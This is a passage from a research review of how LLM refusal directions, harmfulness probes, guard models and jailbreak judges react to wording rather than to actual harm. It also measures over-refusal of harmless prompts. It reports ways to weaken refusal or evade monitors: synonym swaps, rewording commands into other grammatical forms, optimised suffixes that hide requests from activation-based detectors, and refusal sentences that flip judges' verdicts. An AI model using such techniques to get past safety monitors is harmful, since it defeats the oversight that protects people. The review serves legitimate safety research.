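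Translation provides a similar test. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on XSTest in English and applied them to machine translations. On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC was 0.993 in French and 0.964 in Mandarin, but 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. With AdvBench and Alpaca in place of XSTest, the AUC was at least 0.977 in every language, so the failure was not visible on the easier test.

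The high scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the probes were tested on translations of the same English prompts they were trained on. A probe might have matched a French question to its English original without detecting whether it was harmful. Testing the probes on translated questions of types left out of training would check for this.

### What each control can rule out

The size of a probe's advantage depends heavily on what the two classifiers trained on and where researchers tested them.

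| Test | Training data | Probes, AUC | Best text-only classifier, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, new question types (Tsatsos) | Other XSTest types | 0.878–0.931 | 0.728 |
| OR-Bench (Tsatsos) | XSTest | 0.669–0.840 | 0.640 |
| External source (Li and colleagues) | Other sources | 0.873–0.886 | 0.607 |
| Same-topic pairs (Schwarz) | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.701–0.860 | 0.567 |
| Same-topic pairs (Schwarz) | Other pairs | 0.980–0.995 | 0.955 |

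Matching the vocabulary rules out only the words that both classes share as an explanation for a probe's accuracy. The rest of the sentence can still differ in XSTest, as can the requested action in Schwarz's pairs. Matching only the length controls for even less. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with equal numbers of words, and its probes still reached an AUC of at least 0.999. Length can't explain this result, but the two classes came from different sources and could differ in almost any other way.

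A text-only baseline can show whether the matching worked. If word counts separate the pairs, the text still contains useful cues. A probe that beats the baseline must be using something the baseline can't extract, but this could be synonyms, grammar or topic as easily as harm. Any probe also looks good next to a weak baseline, and a baseline's strength can depend heavily on its training data. On Schwarz's pairs, the same kind of word-count classifier scored 0.535 with one training set and 0.955 with another. If a probe only matches the baseline's score, that doesn't show that the probe relies on words.

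Holding out whole datasets tests whether a probe relies on quirks of a single source. Balani and Panda split XSTest at random and got an AUC of 0.997 in English, while Tsatsos held out whole question types and got 0.878 to 0.931. The models and methods differed, but part of the gap is probably because a random split puts closely related questions in both the training and test sets. Holding out datasets can't rule out a cue that all the sources share. If harmful prompts in every dataset contain alarming words, a keyword detector will do well on each new one. A poor result is ambiguous too, because the new dataset may use a different definition of unsafe.

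### How much of the score is appearance

The figures from Tsatsos allow a rough estimate. Let $r$ be the share of prompts that a probe flags. Harmless prompts that sound alarming account for a fraction

$$\frac{r_{\text{hard harmless}} - r_{\text{ordinary}}}{r_{\text{toxic}} - r_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

of the rise in flags between ordinary and toxic prompts. For Llama this is $(35-1)/(59-1)$, or 59%. For the largest Qwen model it is $(29-0)/(81-0)$, or 36%, and the other two models fall between them. So on this test, roughly a third to three fifths of the probes' response appears when a prompt only sounds harmful.

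The toxic prompts may also sound more alarming than the harmless ones, so the remainder isn't necessarily a response to harm. Mislabelled prompts in the hard subset would push the estimate in the opposite direction. The fraction applies only to one threshold and one benchmark, and Schwarz's results suggest that better training could change it.

Appearance can affect full guard models in the same way. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) identified a direction in Qwen3Guard that tracks how explicitly a request is worded. Adding it to the activations changed the guard's verdict from safe to unsafe while the text stayed the same. A direction learned from harmless prompts had nearly the same effect.

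*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) supports the opposing view. It found a stable direction for harmful intent in 12 models, using only 100 labelled examples per class, and the direction also worked on three held-out benchmarks. But if the harmful prompts in those benchmarks also sound harmful, the direction may be detecting wording rather than intent.

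Evidence is lacking on harmful requests that sound ordinary. A decisive test would include harmful and harmless requests, each in both alarming and neutral wording, so that researchers could measure how much harmfulness and wording each affect the score. Golchin and Wetter's rewritten requests, which keep the intent but lose the sinister wording, could supply some of the harmful requests in neutral wording. The test should also include pairs of harmful and harmless requests that use exactly the same words in different roles, like the victim and the stalker, so that word counts can't separate them whatever the training data.

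Several people would need to write the prompts independently and agree on the labels, and the test would have to use writers and topics absent from the training data. The text-only baseline should include a pretrained sentence model trained on the same labels as the probe, so that neither has an advantage from knowing synonyms. Researchers should also fix the threshold in advance and report the share of harmful requests caught at a low false-alarm rate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* describes a deployed nine-billion-parameter classifier with an AUC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

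## What the refusal direction responds to

Unlike a probe, the refusal direction affects whether a model refuses. If it responds to words, wording affects the decision itself, which could explain over-refusal. We would need another explanation if it responds to the request as a whole.

Arditi and colleagues couldn't settle this, because their harmful and harmless instructions differed in both wording and purpose. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, changed single words and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They tested eight open chat models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

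### Adding one word

Zhang and colleagues took 130 harmful prompts that all eight models answered at least some of the time. They added one harm word unrelated to the request, such as "bomb" or "hack", to the end of each prompt. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

On a larger set of prompts, the researchers also asked Qwen3.5-4B in a separate chat to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. The added word still raised refusal by 33 points on prompts where the model named it with a probability above 90%.

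These requests were harmful, so refusing them more often isn't a mistake. The researchers then added ten of the most potent words to 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Refusal rose by 37 points more than with neutral words. However, in 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. A recipe request that ends in a sexual term is no longer clearly a recipe request, so the model may have been responding to a strange request rather than to the word alone.

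### A direction built from words

To find out what the added words had in common, Zhang and colleagues combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair had a harm word and a neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For each prompt $p$ and pair $w$, they subtracted the activations at the readout position with the neutral word from those with the harm word, which removes the effect of adding just any word. They then split the difference into four parts:

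$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all prompts and pairs, $A_p$ is the part specific to the prompt, $B_w$ is the part specific to the pair, and $I_{pw}$ is the remainder. Suppose there were only two prompts and two pairs, and the differences were single numbers: 5 and 3 for the first prompt, 3 and 1 for the second. The average is 3. The first prompt adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, and the same goes for the pairs. This accounts for all four numbers, so every $I_{pw}$ is zero.

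In Qwen3.5-4B, the shared part made up 30% of the total squared size, the prompt part 32%, the word part 15% and the remainder 23%. For 21 of the 24 harm words, the average shift pointed in nearly the same direction as $\mu$, with cosines of 0.82 to 0.96. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effect on refusal.

These shares are evidence against a simple keyword counter. If each word had a fixed effect, the shift would consist only of the shared part and the word part, but the other two parts make up 55% of it. However, the shares describe the whole shift, some of which may be unrelated to refusal.

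The shared part $\mu$ supplies the direction. Zhang and colleagues tested it on prompts and words they had not used to compute it. Harm words moved the activations along the direction in 95% of cases, and larger shifts went with larger rises in refusal (a rank correlation of 0.65). The researchers then computed such a direction for each model and added or subtracted 1.5 times the model's average shift. The table gives the changes in refusal in percentage points. The last two columns use a partly different set of prompts from the first.

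| Model | One harm word added | Direction subtracted after adding the word | Direction added to the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | +10 | −10 | +11 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +38 | −28 | +39 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +37 | −27 | +34 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +46 | −22 | +25 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +49 | −25 | +28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +29 | −11 | +4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | +18 | −11 | +9 |
| Phi-4-mini | +11 | −9 | +10 |

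Subtracting the direction undid 41% to 92% of the added word's effect. Random directions of the same size changed refusal by at most two points. A direction computed entirely from words therefore controls refusal in all eight models, although it may differ from the one Arditi and colleagues computed from whole requests.

The refusal direction also affects over-refusal more than refusal of harmful requests. When the researchers subtracted three times the average shift from Qwen3.5-4B, refusal of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts fell by 21.5 points, from 88.6%, while refusal of its toxic prompts fell by only 4.1 points, from 98.6%. We would expect this if the direction reflected wording more than harm. But the toxic prompts may also have started so far above the threshold for refusal that the same subtraction took few of them below it.

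### Scoring 71,583 words

Zhang and colleagues next used the direction to score 71,583 words. They added each word to 48 harmless OR-Bench prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, and averaged how far the word moved the activations along the direction. Two halves of the prompts gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.95.

Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes increased refusal the most, while weapon and hacking words had a somewhat smaller effect. Harmless style words ranked lowest, and some of them lowered refusal. The researchers had first guessed that words suggesting a legitimate purpose would lower refusal, but none of the words they chose did. The model followed the style words as instructions, so these words also changed the request.

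To test the ranking, they took 40 words from across it and added them to 64 new prompts that the model refused about half the time. The lowest-ranked words lowered refusal by 16.5 points, and the highest-ranked raised it by 36.7. The ranking predicted the order of the 40 effects with a correlation of 0.92. In the other seven models, each with its own ranking, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

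But a word's score depends on the prompts around it. A second ranking, made with ordinary harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, correlated at only 0.32 with the first. "Bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th, and "meth" from the 98th to the 42nd. Rankings also differed between models, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.81, though 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models.

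### Replacing one word

Replacing a word with a synonym is a better test than adding a word, because it can leave the meaning of the request unchanged. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that a model refused, found the word that contributed most to the shift, and replaced it with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that contributed almost nothing changed refusal by at most two points.

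A language model had written the synonyms, so the researchers asked two other models whether each edited prompt still made the same request. GPT-6 Luna accepted 61% of the swaps and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79%. On the swaps both models accepted, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points. So wording alone affects refusal, but probably by less than the full results suggest.

A similar procedure lowered refusal of OR-Bench's toxic prompts by 8 to 23 points. For a quarter of these prompts, the word had no suitable synonym because it named the harm itself. Asking whether a model responds to the word or to the request makes little sense for those prompts.

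Zhang and colleagues also found that activation along the direction depends on context. XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts share words such as "kill", yet activations along the direction separated the safe prompts from the unsafe ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.998. A direction that responded only to the shared words would have scored 0.5. The surrounding words might each shift the activation separately, with "person" raising it and "process" lowering it, but the direction would still reflect more than the presence of an alarming word.

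### Where the model computes the shift

An earlier account blamed over-refusal on attention. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, had two open chat models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, classify XSTest prompts as safe or unsafe. They measured each word's influence by

$$I = \Big|\sum_h A_h \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_h}\Big|,$$

where $A_h$ is the weight that attention head $h$ gives the word and $L$ is the loss on the model's prediction. The measure is large when the weight is large and changing it would change the prediction. Words such as "kill" had a similar influence in safe and unsafe prompts, and a system prompt that stressed safety increased it. Shi and colleagues concluded that models pay too much attention to harmful words and too little to the whole sentence. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) likewise found that words such as "dangerous" and "explode"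 had an above-average influence, and traced over-refusal to the early layers.

In Qwen3.5-4B, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that near the end of the prompt, the model attended no more to a harm word than to its neutral partner. The MLP steps contributed 73% of the shift along the refusal direction, and attention directly to the word contributed about 1%. Nearly all of the shift appeared from layer 18 of 32 onwards.

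The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. MLP steps don't move information between positions, so something else must have carried information about the word to the readout position. In this model, 24 of the 32 layers use recurrent components instead of ordinary attention, and these components wrote another 24% of the shift. Information could also reach the readout position in several steps, through the tokens in between.

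If attention brings one unit of signal to the readout position and the MLPs then add 73 more, counting what each component writes gives attention a share of about 1%. Shi and colleagues' measure could give it a much larger share, because the MLPs would have had nothing to amplify without that first unit. The studies also used different models and tasks. Still, the finding that a harm word gets no extra attention is evidence against the idea that models attend too much to such words. Shi and colleagues' main comparison couldn't test this idea, because it compared the same harm word in safe and unsafe sentences rather than a harm word with a neutral one.

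A shift that appears this late could still be a reaction to surface wording. The layer where a network computes something is weak evidence of what the computation depends on, because a model could look up a word's associations in layer 25 as easily as in layer 2.

There is some evidence for such a lookup. A linear model given only a word's embedding, before the network has processed any context, predicts the word's score with a correlation of 0.78. But embeddings capture much of a word's meaning, so this doesn't reduce the effect to spelling or familiarity. The score also depends on the surrounding prompt, so each word doesn't have one fixed score. The effect is still shallow in the sense that matters most for safety, because swapping in a synonym can change whether the model refuses, even when the request stays the same.

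The added-word experiments would be more informative if the prompt also included an instruction to ignore the last word as a typing error. A model that still refused would then be reacting to a word it had been told to ignore.

### Commands and other sentence forms

Wording can affect refusal even when no word is openly harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful training examples, removed the openly harmful words, and treated the remaining phrasing as a possible trigger for refusal. Among harmless queries, those that a model refused had activations closer to those of the remaining phrasing than those it answered did.

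Grammar seems to be part of that phrasing. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, keeping the meaning. They tested 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and measured the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts. This share was 15 to 71 percentage points higher with the most effective form for each model than with commands.

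Probes trained only on commands distinguished harmful requests from similar-sounding harmless ones with about 70% accuracy, whatever form the request took. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models' representation of harm stays intact when refusal fails. But 70% isn't high when guessing gives 50%. Rewriting the requests also kept most of their content words, so a probe that responded to vocabulary would have been just as stable across forms.

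In a more direct steering experiment on a small Gemma model, they used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in layer 5 that responds to commands. Amplifying it made the model refuse every harmful request not phrased as a command that it had previously answered, and 49% to 66% of the harmless ones. Amplifying random features to the same strength made it refuse only 18% of the harmful requests. Weakening the command feature made the model answer 23% of the harmful commands it had refused, but it gave harmful answers to only 8% of the commands. Grammar therefore affects refusal but doesn't fully determine it.

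The perfect success rate is partly due to how the researchers set the strength. They increased it until activation along Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction passed the level typical of refused prompts. They used the same strength for the random features, but this may not have produced the same activation along that direction. Increasing each random feature's strength until activation reached the same level would be a fairer comparison.

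Klerings and colleagues trace the problem to training data. Three public datasets used to train chat models heavily over-represented commands. Harmful prompts in WildGuard's data also tend to be commands. Training on more varied grammar reduced the highest attack success rate from 85% to 8% without harming general abilities.

### Harm and trigger words varied separately

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, reports evidence that refusal depends mainly on whether a prompt is harmful. Kwon sorted harmful and harmless prompts by whether they contained trigger words from a fixed list, and measured how often two small models refused each group.

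| Prompts | Qwen2.5-1.5B refused | SmolLM2-1.7B refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | 100% | 66% |
| Harmful, without trigger words | 100% | 59% |
| Harmless, with trigger words | 59% | 12% |
| Harmless, without trigger words | 8% | |

Qwen refused every harmful prompt, so trigger words couldn't have raised its refusal rate on those prompts. SmolLM2's results are more informative because it refused less often. Trigger words changed its refusal rate on harmful prompts by only seven points, and it refused harmful prompts without trigger words far more often than harmless prompts with them.

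Kwon's harmful prompts all came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from other collections, so the comparison also reflects any difference between the sources. A list of trigger words can also miss cues in AdvBench that are made of neutral words, such as "without getting caught". When Zhang and colleagues deleted phrases of this kind from harmless prompts, refusal fell by 4 to 50 points, although the deletions also changed what the prompts asked for.

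The choice of prompts may explain much of the disagreement. Kwon used plain harmful requests, which are usually well above the threshold for refusal, so a single word rarely changes the outcome. Zhang and colleagues often chose prompts that models refused only sometimes, where a small shift can change the outcome. Refusal could therefore depend on harm in clear cases and on wording in borderline ones.

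### More than one direction

A single direction may be too simple a description of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by gradient descent instead of taking the difference of mean activations. A direction qualified if adding it made a model refuse harmless prompts, and if removing it made the model answer harmful ones without changing its replies to harmless ones. Removing these directions lowered scores on a truthfulness test about 40% less than removing the difference of means did. The difference of means therefore seems to capture more than refusal.

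They then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Such a region, a refusal cone, has the form

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\},$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are perpendicular to one another. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them, which already contains infinitely many directions. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, though some directions in the larger cones worked poorly.

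All the directions in a cone could still act through the same later step. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that don't affect each other, so that removing one leaves the activations along the others unchanged at every layer, and they found several. In a small Gemma model, removing more of these directions together weakened refusal further, which suggests that they act through different mechanisms. An optimised suffix also reduced activation along one of them, so that direction responds to text and not only to artificial steering. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they optimised every direction for the same target replies.

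*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also found that removing one direction isn't enough to stop every kind of refusal. Removing the direction for safety refusals almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or asked for something a language model can't do. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusal much more broadly.

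If there are several mechanisms, one might depend on words and another on the request. Scoring the vocabulary along each of the independent directions, as Zhang and colleagues did along theirs, would show whether the directions differ in this way.

Kwon argues that the signal that predicts refusal is also spread over several dimensions. Under a weak prefill attack, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and complied with the other 29. The difference between the two groups' mean activations predicted the outcome with an AUC of only 0.648. The best such direction from any layer and position reached 0.727, while a full linear probe reached about 0.85.

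These figures are weaker evidence for the conclusion than they seem, because a linear probe also reads activations along a single direction, given by its weights. The gap shows that the difference of means is a poor choice of direction. Suppose one activation equals the decision plus some unrelated quantity, and another equals the unrelated quantity alone. If that quantity has the same average in both groups, the difference of means uses only the first activation, so its reading is noisy. Subtracting the second activation from the first also uses a single direction, and it recovers the decision exactly.

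The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for the probe's advantage runs from 0.05 to 0.33. Kwon found a similar advantage in Qwen models of other sizes but none in SmolLM2. Steering along the difference of means had no effect on refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues' interventions are therefore better evidence for several dimensions.

### What ablating one direction can test

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that removing one direction can't test whether a model needs the information along it, because that information usually remains elsewhere in the model.

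In Jiang's example, a network stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction gives $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second copy. Performance collapses if the rest of the network uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second. In both cases, the network needs $y$ and still contains it after the ablation.

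Jiang tested this on small networks that tracked brackets or checked whether a string had an odd number of ones. After the ablation, new probes were as accurate as the originals. Jiang then removed one direction after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. In two pretrained models, this reduced relative accuracy on the task by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

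None of these tasks involved refusal, but the same reasoning applies. Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer and position, which is more thorough than removing a direction at one layer, but other directions could still encode information about harm. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that a model without the refusal direction no longer represents which requests are harmful.

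Similarly, if a model still refused harmful requests after researchers ablated Zhang and colleagues' direction, it might be using information about harm words stored elsewhere. Researchers could check whether such information remains by training a new probe to detect harm words after the ablation.

### The last token of an instruction

The harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues raises a related problem, because they read it at the last token of the instruction. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, examined directions of this kind in chat models with one billion parameters, built from 75 separate pretraining runs. They computed each harm direction from 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions. They then measured how much of the variation along it depends only on which token ends the instruction:

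$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_k n_k(\bar z_k - \bar z)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of prompt $i$ along the direction, $\bar z$ is the average over all prompts, and $\bar z_k$ is the average over the $n_k$ prompts that end in token $k$. If two prompts that end in a full stop have activations of 1 and 2, and two that end in "bank" have activations of 5 and 6, then $\eta^2$ is 16/17, or about 0.94.

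In 71 of the 75 runs, $\eta^2$ was between 0.97 and 0.99, so the last token explained almost all of the variation. In the other four it was between 0.03 and 0.05. $\eta^2$ would be trivially high if nearly every prompt ended in a different token, but then it would have been high in those four runs too.

A difference in how the instructions end probably explains the result. Of the harmful instructions, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. A direction can therefore separate the two groups at this position largely by distinguishing words from punctuation. Chang and colleagues concluded that the harm direction "cannot single out refusal" and stopped using it as a comparison for the refusal direction.

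The result concerns how activations vary along the direction, so the activations could still contain information about harm at that position. After the researchers subtracted the average for each last token, the remainder accounted for only a few per cent of the original variation. It was still systematic, with a typical correlation of 0.74 between models from different runs on the same data.

If Zhao and colleagues' harmful and harmless instructions differed in final punctuation, some of the clustering at that token could reflect punctuation. Their steering results are harder to explain this way, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that only distinguished words from full stops would change a model's answer about whether a cake recipe could cause harm.

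Closely matched prompts would reduce the problem. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses 269 sets of four prompts. In each set, two prompts give a model different reasons to refuse, and the other two are controls that keep the topic, key terms and structure but remove the reason for refusing.

The last token has less effect on activation along the refusal direction, explaining 19% to 57% of the variation at the readout position in Chang and colleagues' models. To test whether this effect mattered for behaviour, they compared pairs of models from different pretraining runs on the same data. The model with higher activation along its refusal direction on a given prompt also tended to refuse that prompt more often, with a correlation of 0.575. The correlation was 0.580 after they subtracted the averages for each last token, so the last token can't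 explain this link, though other words in the prompts still could.

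## How far safety monitors can be relied on

The refusal direction responds partly to wording, and so do many probes and guard models. A monitor with this weakness misses harmful requests that sound ordinary and flags harmless ones that sound alarming. Because harmful requests are rare, false alarms can overwhelm an operator. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of them and flags 1% of the rest raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

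### Thresholds on real traffic

Operators usually set the threshold on harmless text, so that the monitor flags, say, 5% of it. This works only if that text resembles what users send. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on four chat models. Four of the detectors read a model's internal signals, and the fifth only looks for improbable text. The one they studied most closely, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of stored harmless and malicious examples. With its threshold set to flag 5% of the instructions in the Dolly dataset, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real users. On WildChat, which also contains real users' messages, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%.

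Each threshold was set using only 200 prompts, so chance could explain some of the excess false alarms, but the researchers calculate that chance alone would rarely raise the false-alarm rate above about 9%. Setting MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower rates, so the kind of text mattered more than the amount.

Resetting a monitor's threshold on the kind of text it will screen corrects the false alarm rate. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a study of moving probes between models, a threshold set for 5% false alarms flagged 27% to 31% of XSTest's safe questions. Setting it on half of those questions reduced the rate to about 5% on the other half. This would work with any score, even one that can't distinguish safe questions from unsafe ones. But at that setting, the share of unsafe questions caught ranged from 6% to 86%, depending on the method.

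A threshold can also fail when the model changes but the text stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless updates to a model could shift a probe's false-alarm rate while its AUC hardly changed. Tsatsos's finding that probes kept their AUC on a model's successors therefore doesn't mean their thresholds would still work. Checking the AUC after an update missed most of the failures. Measuring the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them, and resetting the threshold brought the average rate back to within about 4% of its target.

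### High scores and missed attacks

Tehabsim and colleagues also set thresholds using real users' messages. With these thresholds, false alarms stayed near 5%, but detection of some attacks almost disappeared. Against one attack that uses an optimised suffix, MTK caught 11.4% of the prompts on Llama 2 despite an AUC of 0.942, and 0.2% on Llama 3 despite an AUC of 0.918.

If the scores of harmless and harmful prompts followed normal distributions of equal width, an AUC of 0.942 would mean catching about 72% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The attack's scores instead clustered just below the threshold, so on Llama 2, letting false alarms rise from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection from 11.4% to 100%. Averaged over twelve kinds of attack, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% at a 1% false-alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of monitors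 for AI agents, likewise warns that even a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content.

Tehabsim and colleagues put 850 different harmful requests into the same attack, with and without the suffix. Removing the suffix raised MTK's detection from 11.2% to 93.5% on Llama 2 and from 0.7% to 96.9% on Llama 3, but made almost no difference on Mistral. On the Llama models, the suffix therefore hid requests from a detector that reads activations, even though it was optimised only to prevent refusal.

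MTK flags prompts whose position among its stored examples is unusual for a harmless prompt. That isn't the same as measuring harm, so this result doesn't show that the suffix erased the model's representation of harm. The detector that looks for improbable text caught every prompt of the original attack on three of the four models, but only 12% to 25% of fluent attacks on average over the twelve kinds.

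### What one checkpoint can show

A monitor that passes every test has done so with only one set of weights, and developers often retrain their models. Chang and colleagues studied how far weaknesses carry over between models, using 150 chat models with one billion parameters each. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders. Each chat model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. They measured its weakness on a prompt as the share of its answers that were not refusals.

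The researchers then correlated these weaknesses between pairs of models. With only 20 answers per prompt, sampling noise would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly, so they used a standard correction:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}},$$

where $r$ is the measured correlation and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the models' reliabilities, meaning how well each model's results agree with a repeat of its own test. For example, a measured correlation of 0.930 between two models with reliabilities of 0.945 becomes 0.984.

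That was also the average for two copies of the same pretraining run. Different runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, and runs on different data at 0.779. Which prompts succeed therefore depends much more on the pretraining run than on the dataset, although the dataset strongly affects how often a model fails. Repeating a run with the same random seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because computations on graphics processors are not exactly reproducible.

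The most effective attack carried over less well than these correlations might suggest. Of 91 attack templates, the best one on a given model stayed the best in 67% of pairs after new safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. The top place is a fragile measure because each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so near-ties can easily swap. But even when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, the order reversed in 2.2% of cases between copies of one run and in 25.3% between different runs on the same data.

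A correlation of 0.811 is still high, so testing one checkpoint gives useful information about the next. But the worst case, which a certificate most needs to cover, carries over least. An evaluator could therefore require a new search for attacks whenever a developer replaces the pretrained model a monitor is built on. A lighter check might be enough when only the later training changes, but the copies in this study differed only in the order of their safety examples, and new safety data could change the weaknesses more.

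Chang and colleagues measured refusals in small chat models and did not test guard models. Most guards are fine-tuned language models, so their weaknesses may also depend on the pretraining run. Confirming this would require fine-tuning models from several pretraining runs on the same guard labels.

More direct evidence about monitors comes from Tehabsim and colleagues, who redrew MTK's stored examples while keeping the test prompts fixed. MTK's detection of one attack on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Of about 50 random seeds tried, those in MTK's published configuration gave the highest average AUC for three models and the second highest for the fourth. A result from a single configuration can therefore make a monitor look more dependable than it is.

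### When the judge has the same weakness

Because studies of this size rely on automated judges, Chang and colleagues used WildGuard to decide whether a response was a refusal. Two of the researchers then labelled samples by hand and found that, on jailbreak prompts, about four in ten of the responses WildGuard counted as compliance were refusals. Correcting for this lowered the average rate of non-refusal from 52.8% to 27.8%. The main finding was less affected. In a check on four models, human labels also showed a closer match between copies of one run than between different runs, though the gap was somewhat smaller than with WildGuard's labels.

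In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 human-labelled responses. One was HarmBench's classifier, trained for this task, and the other three were small general-purpose models instructed to grade responses. Gao also added harmless framing around harmful text that each judge had caught, leaving the harmful text unchanged.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Verdicts flipped by harmless framing |
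|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 100% |

A refusal sentence alone flipped 39% to 88% of the general-purpose models' verdicts. Two annotators checked 80 responses whose verdicts had flipped. All 80 were still harmful, though the refusal sentence had misled one annotator in two cases. The HarmBench classifier resisted this framing, but an automated search with access to its weights flipped 21 of 30 confident verdicts.

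The last row is based on only 16 responses, and Gao did not tune the grading instructions. Current frontier models may be much better judges than these small ones. But many published attack success rates come from judges of this kind, and the four judges would have given very different rates for the same responses.

Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but ignores the harm that the judge missed. A fuller correction is

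$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

If Qwen2.5-7B reported a success rate of 10%, the true rate would be about 54%.

Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the 596 responses were harmful and that the HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If a new defence left only 3% of responses harmful, the classifier would still flag about 18%. Multiplying that 18% by the old precision would give an estimate of 15%, five times the true rate. Gao advises measuring the classifier on a hand-labelled sample of the data being evaluated, which avoids this problem.

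A judge can mislead even more if it makes the same mistakes as the monitor. For example, a monitor might miss 40 of 100 harmful responses because they contain a refusal sentence. If that sentence also causes the judge to label all 40 as harmless, the benchmark reports no misses. A judge that made 40 mistakes at random across the 100 responses would still expose about 24 of the monitor's misses. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the judge and the monitor make errors on the same texts, which they can do by having people label a sample of the responses the monitor passed.

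The definition of harm also matters. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 responses that a HarmBench judge had called harmful, only three contained harm that someone could act on. They therefore reported how many attack prompts the detectors caught, not how much harm the detectors prevented.

### Monitors in commercial systems

AI companies have published results on monitors that are larger than the public guards or combine several classifiers. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate models to screen prompts and responses, mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic reports that the system increased computing costs by 23.7%, and that participants in a public bug bounty found one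 universal jailbreak, a method that worked across many requests.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace the earlier design with a cascade. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned language model also reads the conversation, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The researchers ran the system in the background on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the language model, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It added about 3.5% as much computing as their version of the earlier design did.

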